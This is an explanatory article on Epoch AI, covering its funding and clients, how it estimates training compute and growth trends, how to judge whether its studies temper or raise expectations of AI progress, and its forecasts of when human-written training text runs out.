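# Epoch AI's analyses of the limits to AI progress, and which way its work points overall

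## What Epoch AI is, who pays for it and how it studies AI progress

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that gathers data on artificial intelligence to estimate how fast the technology is advancing and what could slow it down. It keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, tests new models, and publishes forecasts. Most of the donations it lists come from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which also funds work on catastrophic risks from AI.

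Critics say this funder's money biases research toward alarm about AI. Others cite Epoch as a counterexample, because some of its best-known work suggests slower or less certain progress than alarmed observers expect. The question is whether its work as a whole supports that claim.

### Origins and output

Epoch began as a spare-time project. Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, recounts how Jaime Sevilla, who started a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020, noticed that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He and Pablo Villalobos began reading hundreds of papers and recording how much computation and data each important model had used. Volunteers joined them in 2021. Early in 2022 the group published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which covered 123 AI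 systems and reached a wide audience. That April the group's members decided to form an organisation and chose its name with the help of a Twitter poll.

In its first year Epoch had 13 staff, the equivalent of nine full-time jobs, and described itself as a group forecasting "transformative" AI, or AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *Making sense of AI*, Epoch now states a broader mission, which is to improve society's understanding of what drives AI, how it is progressing and what effects it has, without serving any particular agenda. Until early 2025 Epoch operated under a fiscal sponsor, a larger nonprofit that gave it a legal home. It is now independent, with its own board. For 2025, Epoch AI (2026) reported 21 full-time staff, $5 million in spending and $10.3 million raised from donors and clients.

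Epoch's most formal publications are reports and papers, of which it published 14 in 2025. It also published 38 "data insights", short notes that each make one point from one chart, and four new "data explorers", which are databases with interactive graphs. Its oldest database listed over 3,700 models as of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Policymakers have used it: the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both applied stricter rules to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Lennart Heim, a member of Epoch's founding group, told Henshall that no other database was as exhaustive.

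Epoch launched the newsletter *Gradient Updates* in December 2024 and published 40 issues in 2025. Erdil (2024) introduced it in *Announcing Gradient Updates* as less formal than a full paper. The essays are signed, and according to Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* page, they give their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse. Clients also commissioned 13 research projects and consultations in 2025. Some of this work led to public reports, such as *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind paid for.

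### The funding ledger

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became a separate organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and took its present name on 18 November 2025. The couple has given more than $4 billion through it, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, to causes including global health, animal rights and AI safety.

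The connection with Epoch is older than Epoch. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged in their 2022 paper that Open Philanthropy was already funding Sevilla. A few months later came the first grant to the new organisation, and Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* files it under "potential risks from advanced AI". Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of donations of $70,000 or more, has nine grants from Coefficient Giving:

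| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
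| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| **Total** | **$47,845,707** | |

The date of the $4,132,488 grant is uncertain. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives the same amount but dates the award, which covers two years, to February 2025 rather than April 2024. The October 2026 grant is almost half of the total and more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025.

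The other donations with stated amounts total about $2.2 million, so roughly 96% of the listed money came from Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000 in two grants during 2026. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $600,000, and Likith Govindaiah gave $400,000. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave $200,000 for a pilot of a new benchmark. Sentinel Bio paid $165,000 for work on AI models in biology, Carl Shulman gave $100,000 for general support, and Girish Sastry gave $100,000 for robotics research. Schmidt Sciences supported a pilot of unsolved mathematics problems, but Epoch does not state the amount.

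Coefficient Giving also uses the research it funds. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its grantmaking on AI governance and policy, told Epoch AI that the funder's strategy depends heavily on when advanced AI will arrive, and that Epoch's reports often supplied numbers for its analysis of that question. This gives the funder a practical reason to want accurate figures, though it may still have a preference about which questions Epoch studies.

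### Clients and safeguards

Several of the companies Epoch measures are also its customers. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and returned in 2026 for an audit of its data and a related project. Google DeepMind has paid for model evaluations and joint research, xAI for evaluations, and Anthropic for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable AI systems are, funded a software engineering benchmark, and the company Blitzy bought software engineering evaluations. The investors Bridgewater Associates' AIA Labs and Sequoia Capital have also hired Epoch, as have the EU's AI Office, Britain's science department and AI Security Institute, the British research agency ARIA, Stanford's AI Index, and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry.

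Epoch does not publish prices for these contracts, but they were probably a small part of its income in 2025. It reports raising $10.3 million that year from donors and clients together, and the donations it dates to 2025 add up to almost $10 million. A grant paid over several years could make this comparison less accurate.

Epoch AI sets the safeguards itself. Before taking on a partner, it says, it asks whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". It prefers work that it can publish, but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics. It does not lobby or recommend policies, but it will describe what a policy would do. For example, it might estimate how many developers a rule would cover if the rule applied above a given amount of training computation. Staff may give personal opinions, and Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025),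 a statement by Sevilla, says that they disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for society, a question on which the organisation takes no side.

Epoch also holds AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these stocks would gain value in the same scenarios in which its work matters most. Epoch therefore does a little better financially when the AI industry does well.

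### What Epoch counts

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Training adjusts those numbers step by step until the model gets good at predicting text. The model processes text in *tokens*, units of about 0.8 of an English word. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication.

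Where a developer discloses the size of the model and of its training data, a simple formula gives the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

EleutherAI, a research group, breaks down the factor of six. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Text used more than once in training is counted each time.

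Developers often disclose less. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that compute can then be calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually reached, typically 30–50% in large training runs. OpenAI said that training its image-generating model ImageGPT took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At a top speed of 125 trillion operations a second and 30% use, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. When even the hardware is secret, Epoch can estimate a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

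The estimates vary a lot in quality. Epoch labels an estimate "confident" if it is 90% confident that the figure is right to within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is speculative because Epoch had only second-hand reports about the model's hardware and training time.

Researchers measure what models can do with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks on which they score and compare models. Models now reach top marks on many benchmarks soon after the benchmarks come out, so Epoch merges dozens of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on that scale in November 2026, five points above the previous best, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. In this field, a *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach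 some stated level. Epoch's staff did not share one in 2024. Sevilla told Henshall that their personal forecasts for AI with effects like those of the industrial revolution ranged from a decade to a century away.

### Fitting a line and extending it

Training compute has grown so much that an ordinary graph is useless for it. The latest models would tower at the right-hand edge and everything earlier would lie flat along the bottom. Epoch therefore plots the logarithm of compute, so that each step up the axis means ten times more. Steady percentage growth then appears as a straight line:

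log₁₀(compute) = a + b × year

Standard regression finds the values of *a* and *b* that bring the line closest to the data. The slope *b* gives the yearly growth factor, 10ᵇ. A slope of 0.6 means growth of about 4x a year, or one doubling every six months. Five years at that rate is growth of about 1,000x (4⁵ = 1,024). To find the margin of error, researchers redraw the sample of models at random many times, refit the line each time, and report the range that contains 90% of the slopes.

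Sevilla and colleagues used this method in 2022 and found that compute had doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010 and about every six months after that. The six-month figure fell between two earlier estimates. OpenAI researchers had reported a doubling time of 3.4 months, based on only 15 systems, while another analyst had argued that growth nearly stalled after 2018. Compute that doubles every six months grows 4x in a year, compared with more than 11x at the rate OpenAI reported, so Epoch's founding paper already described slower growth than the best-known estimate of the time.

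A fitted line still depends on which models researchers choose to include. Sevilla and colleagues drew a separate, slower line for the very largest models, with a doubling time of about ten months, and admitted that they had first picked those models by intuition. In May 2024 Epoch AI redid the analysis with three times as much data. It found that compute for the largest models had grown 4.2x a year since 2018 if it left out two versions of AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go, and 3.3x a year if it included them. Over five years, these rates compound to about 1,300x and 390x.

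Epoch then checked its summary figure, growth of 4–5x a year, against past models. It started from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and projected forward. The largest model of March 2023 should have used 10²⁵ FLOP at 4x a year, or 3 × 10²⁵ at 5x. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch's estimate for it was 2 × 10²⁵. That falls between the two projections, but the GPT-4 estimate is one of the speculative ones, which weakens the test.

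Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a slightly higher current figure of 5x a year since 2020 for the leading language models. The margin of error is 4x to 6x, which compounds over five years to about 1,000x at the low end and almost 7,800x at the high end.

Extending the line also assumes that the causes of past growth in compute will continue. Epoch AI attributed an earlier estimate of about 4x growth a year to developers using about 1.7x as many chips each year, training for about 1.5x as long, and gaining about 1.4x from faster chips. None of these can grow forever. In a 2024 article, Epoch therefore recommended 4–5x a year only as a starting point, before adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

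## What it means for a study to temper claims about AI progress

Whether growth of 4–5x a year counts as fast or slow depends on what a reader expected. Epoch's founding paper, for example, reported slower growth than one earlier estimate and faster growth than another. Judging which way Epoch's work leans therefore requires a definition of "temper" that allows for different expectations.

### Definition

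A study *tempers* claims about AI progress if it gives a particular audience reason to expect slower or less certain progress than they did before. For example, someone who expected AI to do all remote work by 2030 might now have reason to expect it by 2035. Or they might keep 2030 as their best guess but become less certain of it, so that the range they are 90% sure of widens from 2028–2032 to 2028–2045. A study that does the opposite *raises* expectations.

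Under this definition, whether a study tempers a claim depends on the reasons it gives, not on whether it persuades people. People often ignore good evidence and sometimes change their minds because of bad evidence, so a study can temper claims even if its audience's beliefs don't change.

### Why direction depends on the reader

For example, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, gave a median forecast of about 20 years until AI can do all the work that people can do remotely, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He contrasted this with the views of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years, and of economists such as William Nordhaus, who thought there might be more than 100 years left. The three men were not forecasting exactly the same milestone, but that doesn't explain such large gaps.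 Erdil called his own forecast aggressive by most people's standards and bearish by those of the AI field. People who follow AI closely regard him as someone who expects slow progress, and Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses him as its example of long timelines.

Suppose that three readers find a 20-year forecast credible enough to move halfway towards it:

new expectation = ½ × old expectation + ½ × 20 years

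| Expected before | Expects now | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 60 years | 40 years sooner |
| 20 years | 20 years | none, though perhaps more confident |
| 3 years | 11.5 years | 8.5 years later |

The forecast raises the first reader's expectations of progress and tempers the last reader's. Averaging the changes doesn't settle whether it raises or tempers a mixed audience's expectations overall, because the answer can depend on whether the scale is years or proportions. The first reader's expected wait changed by almost five times as many years as the last reader's, but the last reader's changed more in proportion, growing almost fourfold while the first reader's shrank by 40%.

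### Distinctions that affect the label

Titles are a poor guide to findings. Epoch's 2026 newsletters include "Will financing bottleneck AI compute?" and "Is a compute crunch coming?", and neither title indicates the answer. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four possible bottlenecks and concluded that training compute could probably keep growing at about 4x a year until 2030. *AI in 2030* came to a similar conclusion. Sorting by subject would put both under obstacles to progress, although both give most readers reason to expect growth to continue.

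In TIME's *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Erdil said that high-quality data was scarce in fields such as reasoning and mathematics, but that this did not mean AI progress would slow overall.

Views about how soon powerful AI will arrive are also separate from views about how dangerous it will be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a 2023 project, funded by Open Philanthropy, that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. Both groups thought that AI would very probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median estimate of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried participants. Yet by the end of the project the sceptics put the chance of an existential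 catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at 20%.

The groups agreed that powerful AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about how soon afterwards it would replace humans as the main force that determines the future. When the institute asked for a date, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

People working from the same Epoch data also disagree about what to do with it. Epoch AI notes that one co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Another, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which creates data to help AI automate work. In the dispute about funding, critics complain of alarm about danger, but most of Epoch's evidence concerns the speed of AI progress.

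A signed opinion piece is weaker evidence of an organisation's position than a formal report. Epoch puts authors' names on both, but essays in *Gradient Updates* express only their authors' views. Erdil wrote in his essay that many of his colleagues expected AI to automate remote work much sooner than he did. In March 2025 Epoch released Erdil and Barnett's *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025), a podcast on such differences within its research team. The essays show which views Epoch is willing to publish, but not what it has concluded.

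News coverage can obscure this distinction. In May 2025, Epoch AI researcher Josh You wrote *How far can reasoning models scale?*, a newsletter essay about models that work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers give these models an extra stage of training, in which they attempt hard problems and receive feedback. OpenAI had increased the compute for this stage tenfold between two models released four months apart.

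Josh You pointed out that this growth could not last. The extra training of one such model, DeepSeek-R1, had used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, while the largest training runs of any kind had used more than 10²⁶, a gap of about 170x. If developers kept scaling up the extra training tenfold every three to five months, they would close that gap in roughly 7 to 11 months. After that, compute for the extra training could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about 4x a year. Josh You thought that models could improve dramatically before that point, and that progress "may" slow afterwards.

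TechRepublic gave its 2025 article a firmer headline, *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst*. The article's first sentence credited the forecast to research from Epoch, and only the second named Josh You. The Decoder's headline, *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, included both halves of the argument, and its article attributed the expected slowdown in compute growth to You.

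Claims about inputs, measured ability and economic effects can support different conclusions about AI progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists two examples from the same week of November 2026. On the 17th, Epoch published Kelly Hong's test of six leading models on tasks taken from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The next day, Epoch reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year. The spending figure and the index scores give most readers reason to expect fast progress, while the workplace test gives reason for caution about how soon AI will replace staff. All three can be true, because a company can buy far more compute without a matching gain in ability, and a model can lead on benchmarks but still do a job badly.

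A single figure can both support and temper claims of rapid AI progress. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5x a year. That is very fast for an industry of this size, but slower than the surge of 2023.

Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho distinguished AI's abilities from their effects in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), a signed Epoch AI essay. They looked at predictions that automated AI research would lead within a few years to molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at almost the speed of light. They argued that such predictions often consider how capable the AI would be but neglect how hard the technology is to build. A reader could accept their argument and still expect AI's abilities to grow as quickly as before.

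### Three ways to measure net direction

The simplest way to find an organisation's overall direction is to count its publications on each side. The trouble is that the result depends heavily on the rules for counting, as one issue of Epoch's news digest shows. In July 2026 Bogaart and colleagues reported five main pieces of research:

- On a new benchmark that asks models to play a complex board game repeatedly, Epoch found little evidence that they learn from experience.
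- Denain and Ho published their essay on futuristic technology.
- In June, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. This suggested that AI was finding such flaws on a large scale.
- On a benchmark that asks models to rebuild real programs from scratch, the best model scored 56%.
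- GPT-4 had led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release, while no later model had led for much more than three months.

For a reader who expects rapid progress, the board game and the essay temper expectations, and the vulnerabilities raise them. The last two items are ambiguous, because 56% is high or low depending on what the reader expected, and shorter leads could reflect faster progress or closer competition. Without the ambiguous items, two items in the issue temper expectations and one raises them. If the ambiguous items count as signs of fast progress, three raise expectations and two temper them. Without the ambiguous items and the signed essay, one tempers expectations and one raises them.

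Counting also gives a short note the same weight as a long report. Epoch's data insights and newsletter issues far outnumber its reports and papers, so the short formats would dominate any simple count.

Weighting each publication by its reach or use would correct for that, but it brings other problems. Epoch AI counted 987,000 active website users in 2025, and its most visited page was the front page of its benchmark hub. People can use a table of scores to argue for fast or slow progress, so the page's popularity is little evidence of which way Epoch AI's work points. Press coverage is also selective. The TechRepublic headline promoted the bearish half of a two-sided essay, so a tally of headlines would miss the other half. One article is not enough to establish that bearish findings generally get more attention.

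Judging Epoch's work by who uses it can give a different answer from judging it by headlines. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, told Epoch that his team used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the recent rate of software progress for a new forecasting model. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI said that all camps trusted Epoch, at least in federal policy circles in Washington. Readers who trust Epoch are more likely to believe its unwelcome findings. But Epoch chose which testimonials to print, so they are weak evidence of how its whole audience uses its work.

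The most direct method is to ask a specified audience what it expects before and after it encounters the work. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this for the danger of AI, though not for the speed of its progress. They surveyed people at a Harvard event about a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

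Two people are too few to establish that experts react differently. The result still shows why a survey should report each audience separately, because a group that moved the other way does not show up in the overall average. Other weaknesses of the method are that the audience had chosen to attend, answered right after hearing the case for danger, and may have felt pressure to agree with it. The researchers also did not survey a comparison group that had not heard the talk.

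Beliefs may also hardly change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, short readings did not significantly change participants' views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it over eight weeks, and their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. People whose views don't change may have good reasons or may be stubborn, and a survey alone cannot show which. Epoch's own survey for 2025 asked people how its research had supported their work, which does not show whether they now expect AI earlier or later than before.

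### Questions to ask of each study

Since each method can mislead, it is safer to classify studies one at a time and give the reasons for each classification. The classification depends mainly on four questions, and Josh You's essay shows how they apply.

- **What did the authors claim?** The answer should give the finding rather than the topic, and state whether it concerns inputs, ability, economic effects or danger. Josh You's firmest claim was about an input: compute for reasoning training could not keep growing tenfold every few months.
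- **Against which baseline?** This means naming an audience and what it expected at the time. The essay tempered claims for readers who expected that growth to continue for years. It raised expectations for anyone who thought reasoning models had already reached their limit.
- **In whose name?** Josh You wrote in his own name, not Epoch's.
- **How has it fared?** Accuracy is separate from direction, because a forecast that turns out wrong still tempered expectations when it appeared. Vague wording makes accuracy harder to judge. Researchers could in principle check whether growth in reasoning compute fell to about 4x a year, although developers disclose little about it. The statement that progress "may" slow is compatible with almost any outcome.

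## When the supply of human-written training text runs out

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written and put online. This supply grows slowly, but developers have used far more of it each year, so a single training run could eventually use all the text worth training on. Epoch's forecast of when that will happen is among its most widely reported results, and people often cite it as a reason to expect AI progress to slow.

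Epoch has published two versions of *Will we run out of data?* The first (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. The second (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) used a different method and gave a median date of 2028, with an 80% confidence interval of 2026 to 2032.

### Estimating the stock of text

The 2024 version counts public text written by people. It leaves out private messages, images, video and text generated by AI.

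Villalobos and colleagues first used search results to estimate the number of web pages in Google's index. They measured how often words occur in a large sample of web pages, picked 100 words ranging from common to rare, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on 1% of the pages in the sample and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index probably holds about 250 billion pages. A single word gives only a rough estimate, so they combined all 100. Their median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has 75 billion.

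Common Crawl may contain too much English to represent the whole web. About 45% of its pages are in English, but one estimate for the whole web is 20%. Correcting for this would make the estimated stock of text at most 2.25 times larger, which the researchers thought too little to change their conclusions.

Two corrections turn this raw text into what Epoch calls the *effective data stock*:

effective stock = raw tokens × share worth using × gain from repeated reading

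Only some of the raw text is worth using, because much of the web is duplicated or badly written. Models can also learn from the same text more than once. The main evidence for this is a study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, described in Nature's December 2024 feature *The AI revolution is running out of data*. They found that a model learnt as much from reading a dataset four times as from reading the same total amount of new text, but that the benefit fell quickly after that. If, for illustration, there were 500 trillion raw tokens and 20% were good enough to read four times, the effective stock would be 400 trillion.

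Epoch's actual estimate was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The stock also grows. The researchers modelled its growth on the number of internet users, assuming that each user writes a constant amount. This model fitted the number of posts on Reddit better than simpler curves did. But Google's index had not grown steadily over a decade, possibly because old pages disappear. Most studies found that between 2% and 16% of web links break each year.

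### Projecting demand

The researchers projected the size of future datasets in two ways. They extended the historical trend, in which training datasets had been more than doubling each year. They also estimated, from training compute, how much text a developer would need to make good use of that compute.

The second method assumes *compute-optimal training*, which means choosing the model size and dataset size that give the best performance from a fixed amount of compute. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that this takes about 20 tokens per parameter. Combining that ratio with the formula for training compute gives:

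compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

parameters = tokens ÷ 20

compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, a developer with four times as much compute needs only twice as much text. If compute grows 5x a year, the rate in Epoch's current dashboard, compute-optimal datasets grow by √5, or about 2.2x a year.

A stock of 300 trillion tokens would therefore support a training run of 0.3 × (3 × 10¹⁴)², or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The paper gives a higher figure, 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because it uses the stock of about 400 trillion tokens that the researchers expected by 2028. That stock would support 0.3 × (4 × 10¹⁴)², or 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Growth from 300 to 400 trillion tokens in four years is about 7.5% a year.

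A simplified version of the forecast starts with Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In the table, which is in trillions of tokens, the dataset grows by a factor of √5 each year and the stock of text grows by 7.5%.

| Year | Largest dataset | Effective stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 | 300 |
| 2025 | 34 | 323 |
| 2026 | 75 | 347 |
| 2027 | 168 | 373 |
| 2028 | 375 | 401 |
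| 2029 | 839 | 431 |

The lines cross soon after the 2028 row, close to Epoch's median. Epoch's own forecast uses probabilities instead of single numbers and averages the two methods equally. If one method gave a 60% chance that datasets would pass a certain size by 2028 and the other gave 40%, the combined forecast would give 50%. The compute method also allows for slower growth in compute after about 2030, as chips, electricity and money become harder to get.

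Demand for training text grows so fast that even a stock estimate with a tenfold range can give a fairly narrow range of dates for when the text runs out. Pablo Villalobos, the lead author, told Nature that ten times as much text would delay that date by only about three years. The simplified calculation gives a similar figure, because a dataset that grows by a factor of √5 a year becomes ten times larger in just under three years.

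### How overtraining brings the date forward

Many developers deliberately *overtrain* their models, which means they train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal. The smaller model performs somewhat worse than a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute, but it costs less to run.

A footnote in the paper defines the overtraining factor as the number of tokens per parameter divided by the compute-optimal number. "5x" therefore means 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. It does not mean five times as much text. For a fixed amount of compute, 5x overtraining takes √5 times as much text, and 100x overtraining takes ten times as much. In general:

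compute = 0.3 × tokens² ÷ overtraining factor

| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Text needed for the same compute | Compute that 300 trillion tokens support | Epoch's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1x | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2028 |
| 5x | 100 | 2.2x | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2027 |
| 100x | 2,000 | 10x | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2025 |

The paper's own compute figure for 5x overtraining is about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which implies a stock slightly above 300 trillion tokens. The dates in the last column are not strictly comparable, because Epoch calculated the 2027 and 2025 dates from the compute method alone. With little overtraining, that method gives around 2030.

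Both levels of overtraining exist in practice. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, or 11x overtraining. The 8B version was close to 100x.

To see how much developers might overtrain, the researchers modelled a company maximising profit from a fixed compute budget. The more strongly customers respond to price, the more the company gains from a small, cheap model. Depending on the assumptions, the most profitable amount of overtraining ranged from almost none to about 100x. The researchers considered 5x reasonable, partly because developers tend to overtrain their largest models less.

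### Why the date moved

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues made separate forecasts for high-quality text, for all text and for images. They defined high-quality text by what developers were already using. About half of that was web content, some of it selected by readers' votes, and most of the rest came from books, scientific papers, news and code. They estimated how much text existed in digitised books, papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30–50% of a large high-quality dataset. That gave a total estimate of 9 trillion words of high-quality text, or about 11 trillion tokens. The largest datasets at the time had about 2 trillion words.

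Later accounts give different dates for when the 2022 paper expected this text to run out, because they quote different parts of the same forecast. Epoch's 2024 summary gives 2024, while Fortune (2024) described a 2026 cutoff. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a summary published alongside the paper, gave median dates of early and mid-2024 for the two methods, with 90% intervals that ended during 2025. The wording in the paper's abstract was "likely before 2026", and the range in its list of findings was 2023 to 2027. For lower-quality text, the paper forecast 2030 to 2050.

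Two findings from 2023 raised Epoch's estimate of the stock of high-quality text. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues showed that models trained on carefully filtered web text could outperform those trained on curated collections of books and papers. Because web text is much more plentiful, this made the estimate five times larger. Muennighoff's work on training models on the same text more than once increased it by another factor of two to five.

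These changes raise the old estimate of roughly 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, a little below the new central estimate. If datasets grow by a factor of √5 a year, a stock 25 times larger lasts four years longer, so the changes are large enough to explain why the projected date moved from 2024 to 2028.

The 2022 paper was roughly right about how fast datasets would grow. By April 2024, Llama 3's dataset had reached 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, exceeding the paper's likely limit of 9 trillion. But the paper underestimated how much good text existed. Developers could go beyond its limit mainly because they had learnt to filter the web better.

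The revision gave readers who had accepted the 2022 forecast reason to expect a later shortage and therefore more progress. Both versions lowered expectations for readers who had never considered a shortage of text.

### What the authors expected to happen next

Neither version predicted that AI progress would stop. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. They got this figure by polling some of Epoch's staff and taking the geometric mean of the answers, not from the model.

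In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that new techniques would be necessary to keep up progress beyond 2030, and added that "we expect such efforts to succeed". Their main reason was that AI companies spent far more on compute than on data and would move money towards data if it became scarce. The researchers called most of their arguments about alternatives to human-written text qualitative, so the paper's optimism has weaker support than its calculations.

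One stopgap is *undertraining*, the opposite of overtraining. A developer that has run out of text can keep making the model larger. The researchers estimated the benefit with a formula for a model's avoidable error in predicting text:

error = A ÷ parametersᵃ + B ÷ tokensᵇ

The capital and small letters stand for constants that researchers fit to experiments. Adding parameters shrinks the first term towards zero. If the number of tokens stays fixed, the second term stays the same, so the error eventually stops falling. With 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could give the same improvement as scaling up compute-optimal training by up to 100 times, but it would take between 100 and 1,000 times more compute. The authors thought this could keep progress going, at a slowing pace, for another three to six years.

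Synthetic data, produced by AI models, seemed more promising. OpenAI reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion words a year. Models that train repeatedly on other models' output can lose the variety of human writing and get worse, though mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers. AlphaGeometry, a system that solves geometry problems, learnt from 100 million synthetic examples without human demonstrations. It was unclear in 2024 whether this success would carry over to ordinary writing, which is harder to check.

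Other kinds of data looked less useful. The researchers guessed that an image contains about as much information as 30 tokens of text, which made the world's images equivalent to a few hundred trillion tokens and its videos to about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion). Demand was growing so fast that this would not postpone a shortage for long. Private social media posts and messages might hold another two quadrillion tokens and delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But using them would violate people's privacy, and competing companies each hold only part of them.

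Paying people to write more would be too expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The last possibility was to learn more from the same text. Epoch's earlier work had found that developers needed about 2.5 times less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. Part of that gain came from better use of data, but nobody knew how much. The researchers thought that if this part was large enough, it could make up for the lack of new text.

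### How other people used the forecast

News coverage emphasized the shortage more than the expected solutions, though some of the stronger language came from an Epoch researcher. Fortune wrote of a "2- to 8-year cliff" and quoted Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the paper: "There is a serious bottleneck here." Besiroglu said that developers who ran short of data could no longer scale up their models efficiently.

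Nature wrote that AI was likely to run out of training data in about four years, a broader claim than Epoch's, which was about public human text. But most of the article covered ways around the problem, and Villalobos told the magazine, "I don't think anyone is panicking at the large AI companies."

Data Stewards, a website about the use of data, was more sceptical. Discussing a report that cited projections of exhaustion between 2026 and 2032, it argued that growth in AI's abilities might be approaching a "structural ceiling" because of limits on data. Epoch's forecast gives the date when one input might run out. That would limit AI's abilities only if the alternatives failed, which both versions of the paper considered less likely than success.

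### The forecast so far

December 2026 falls in the first year of the forecast's 80% interval, before its median. Nobody outside the leading AI companies can check the forecast directly, because those companies rarely disclose how much text they use. Even developers that release their models may not disclose it. For example, NVIDIA, which hosts Kimi K3, a 2026 model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists the size of the model's text dataset as undisclosed.

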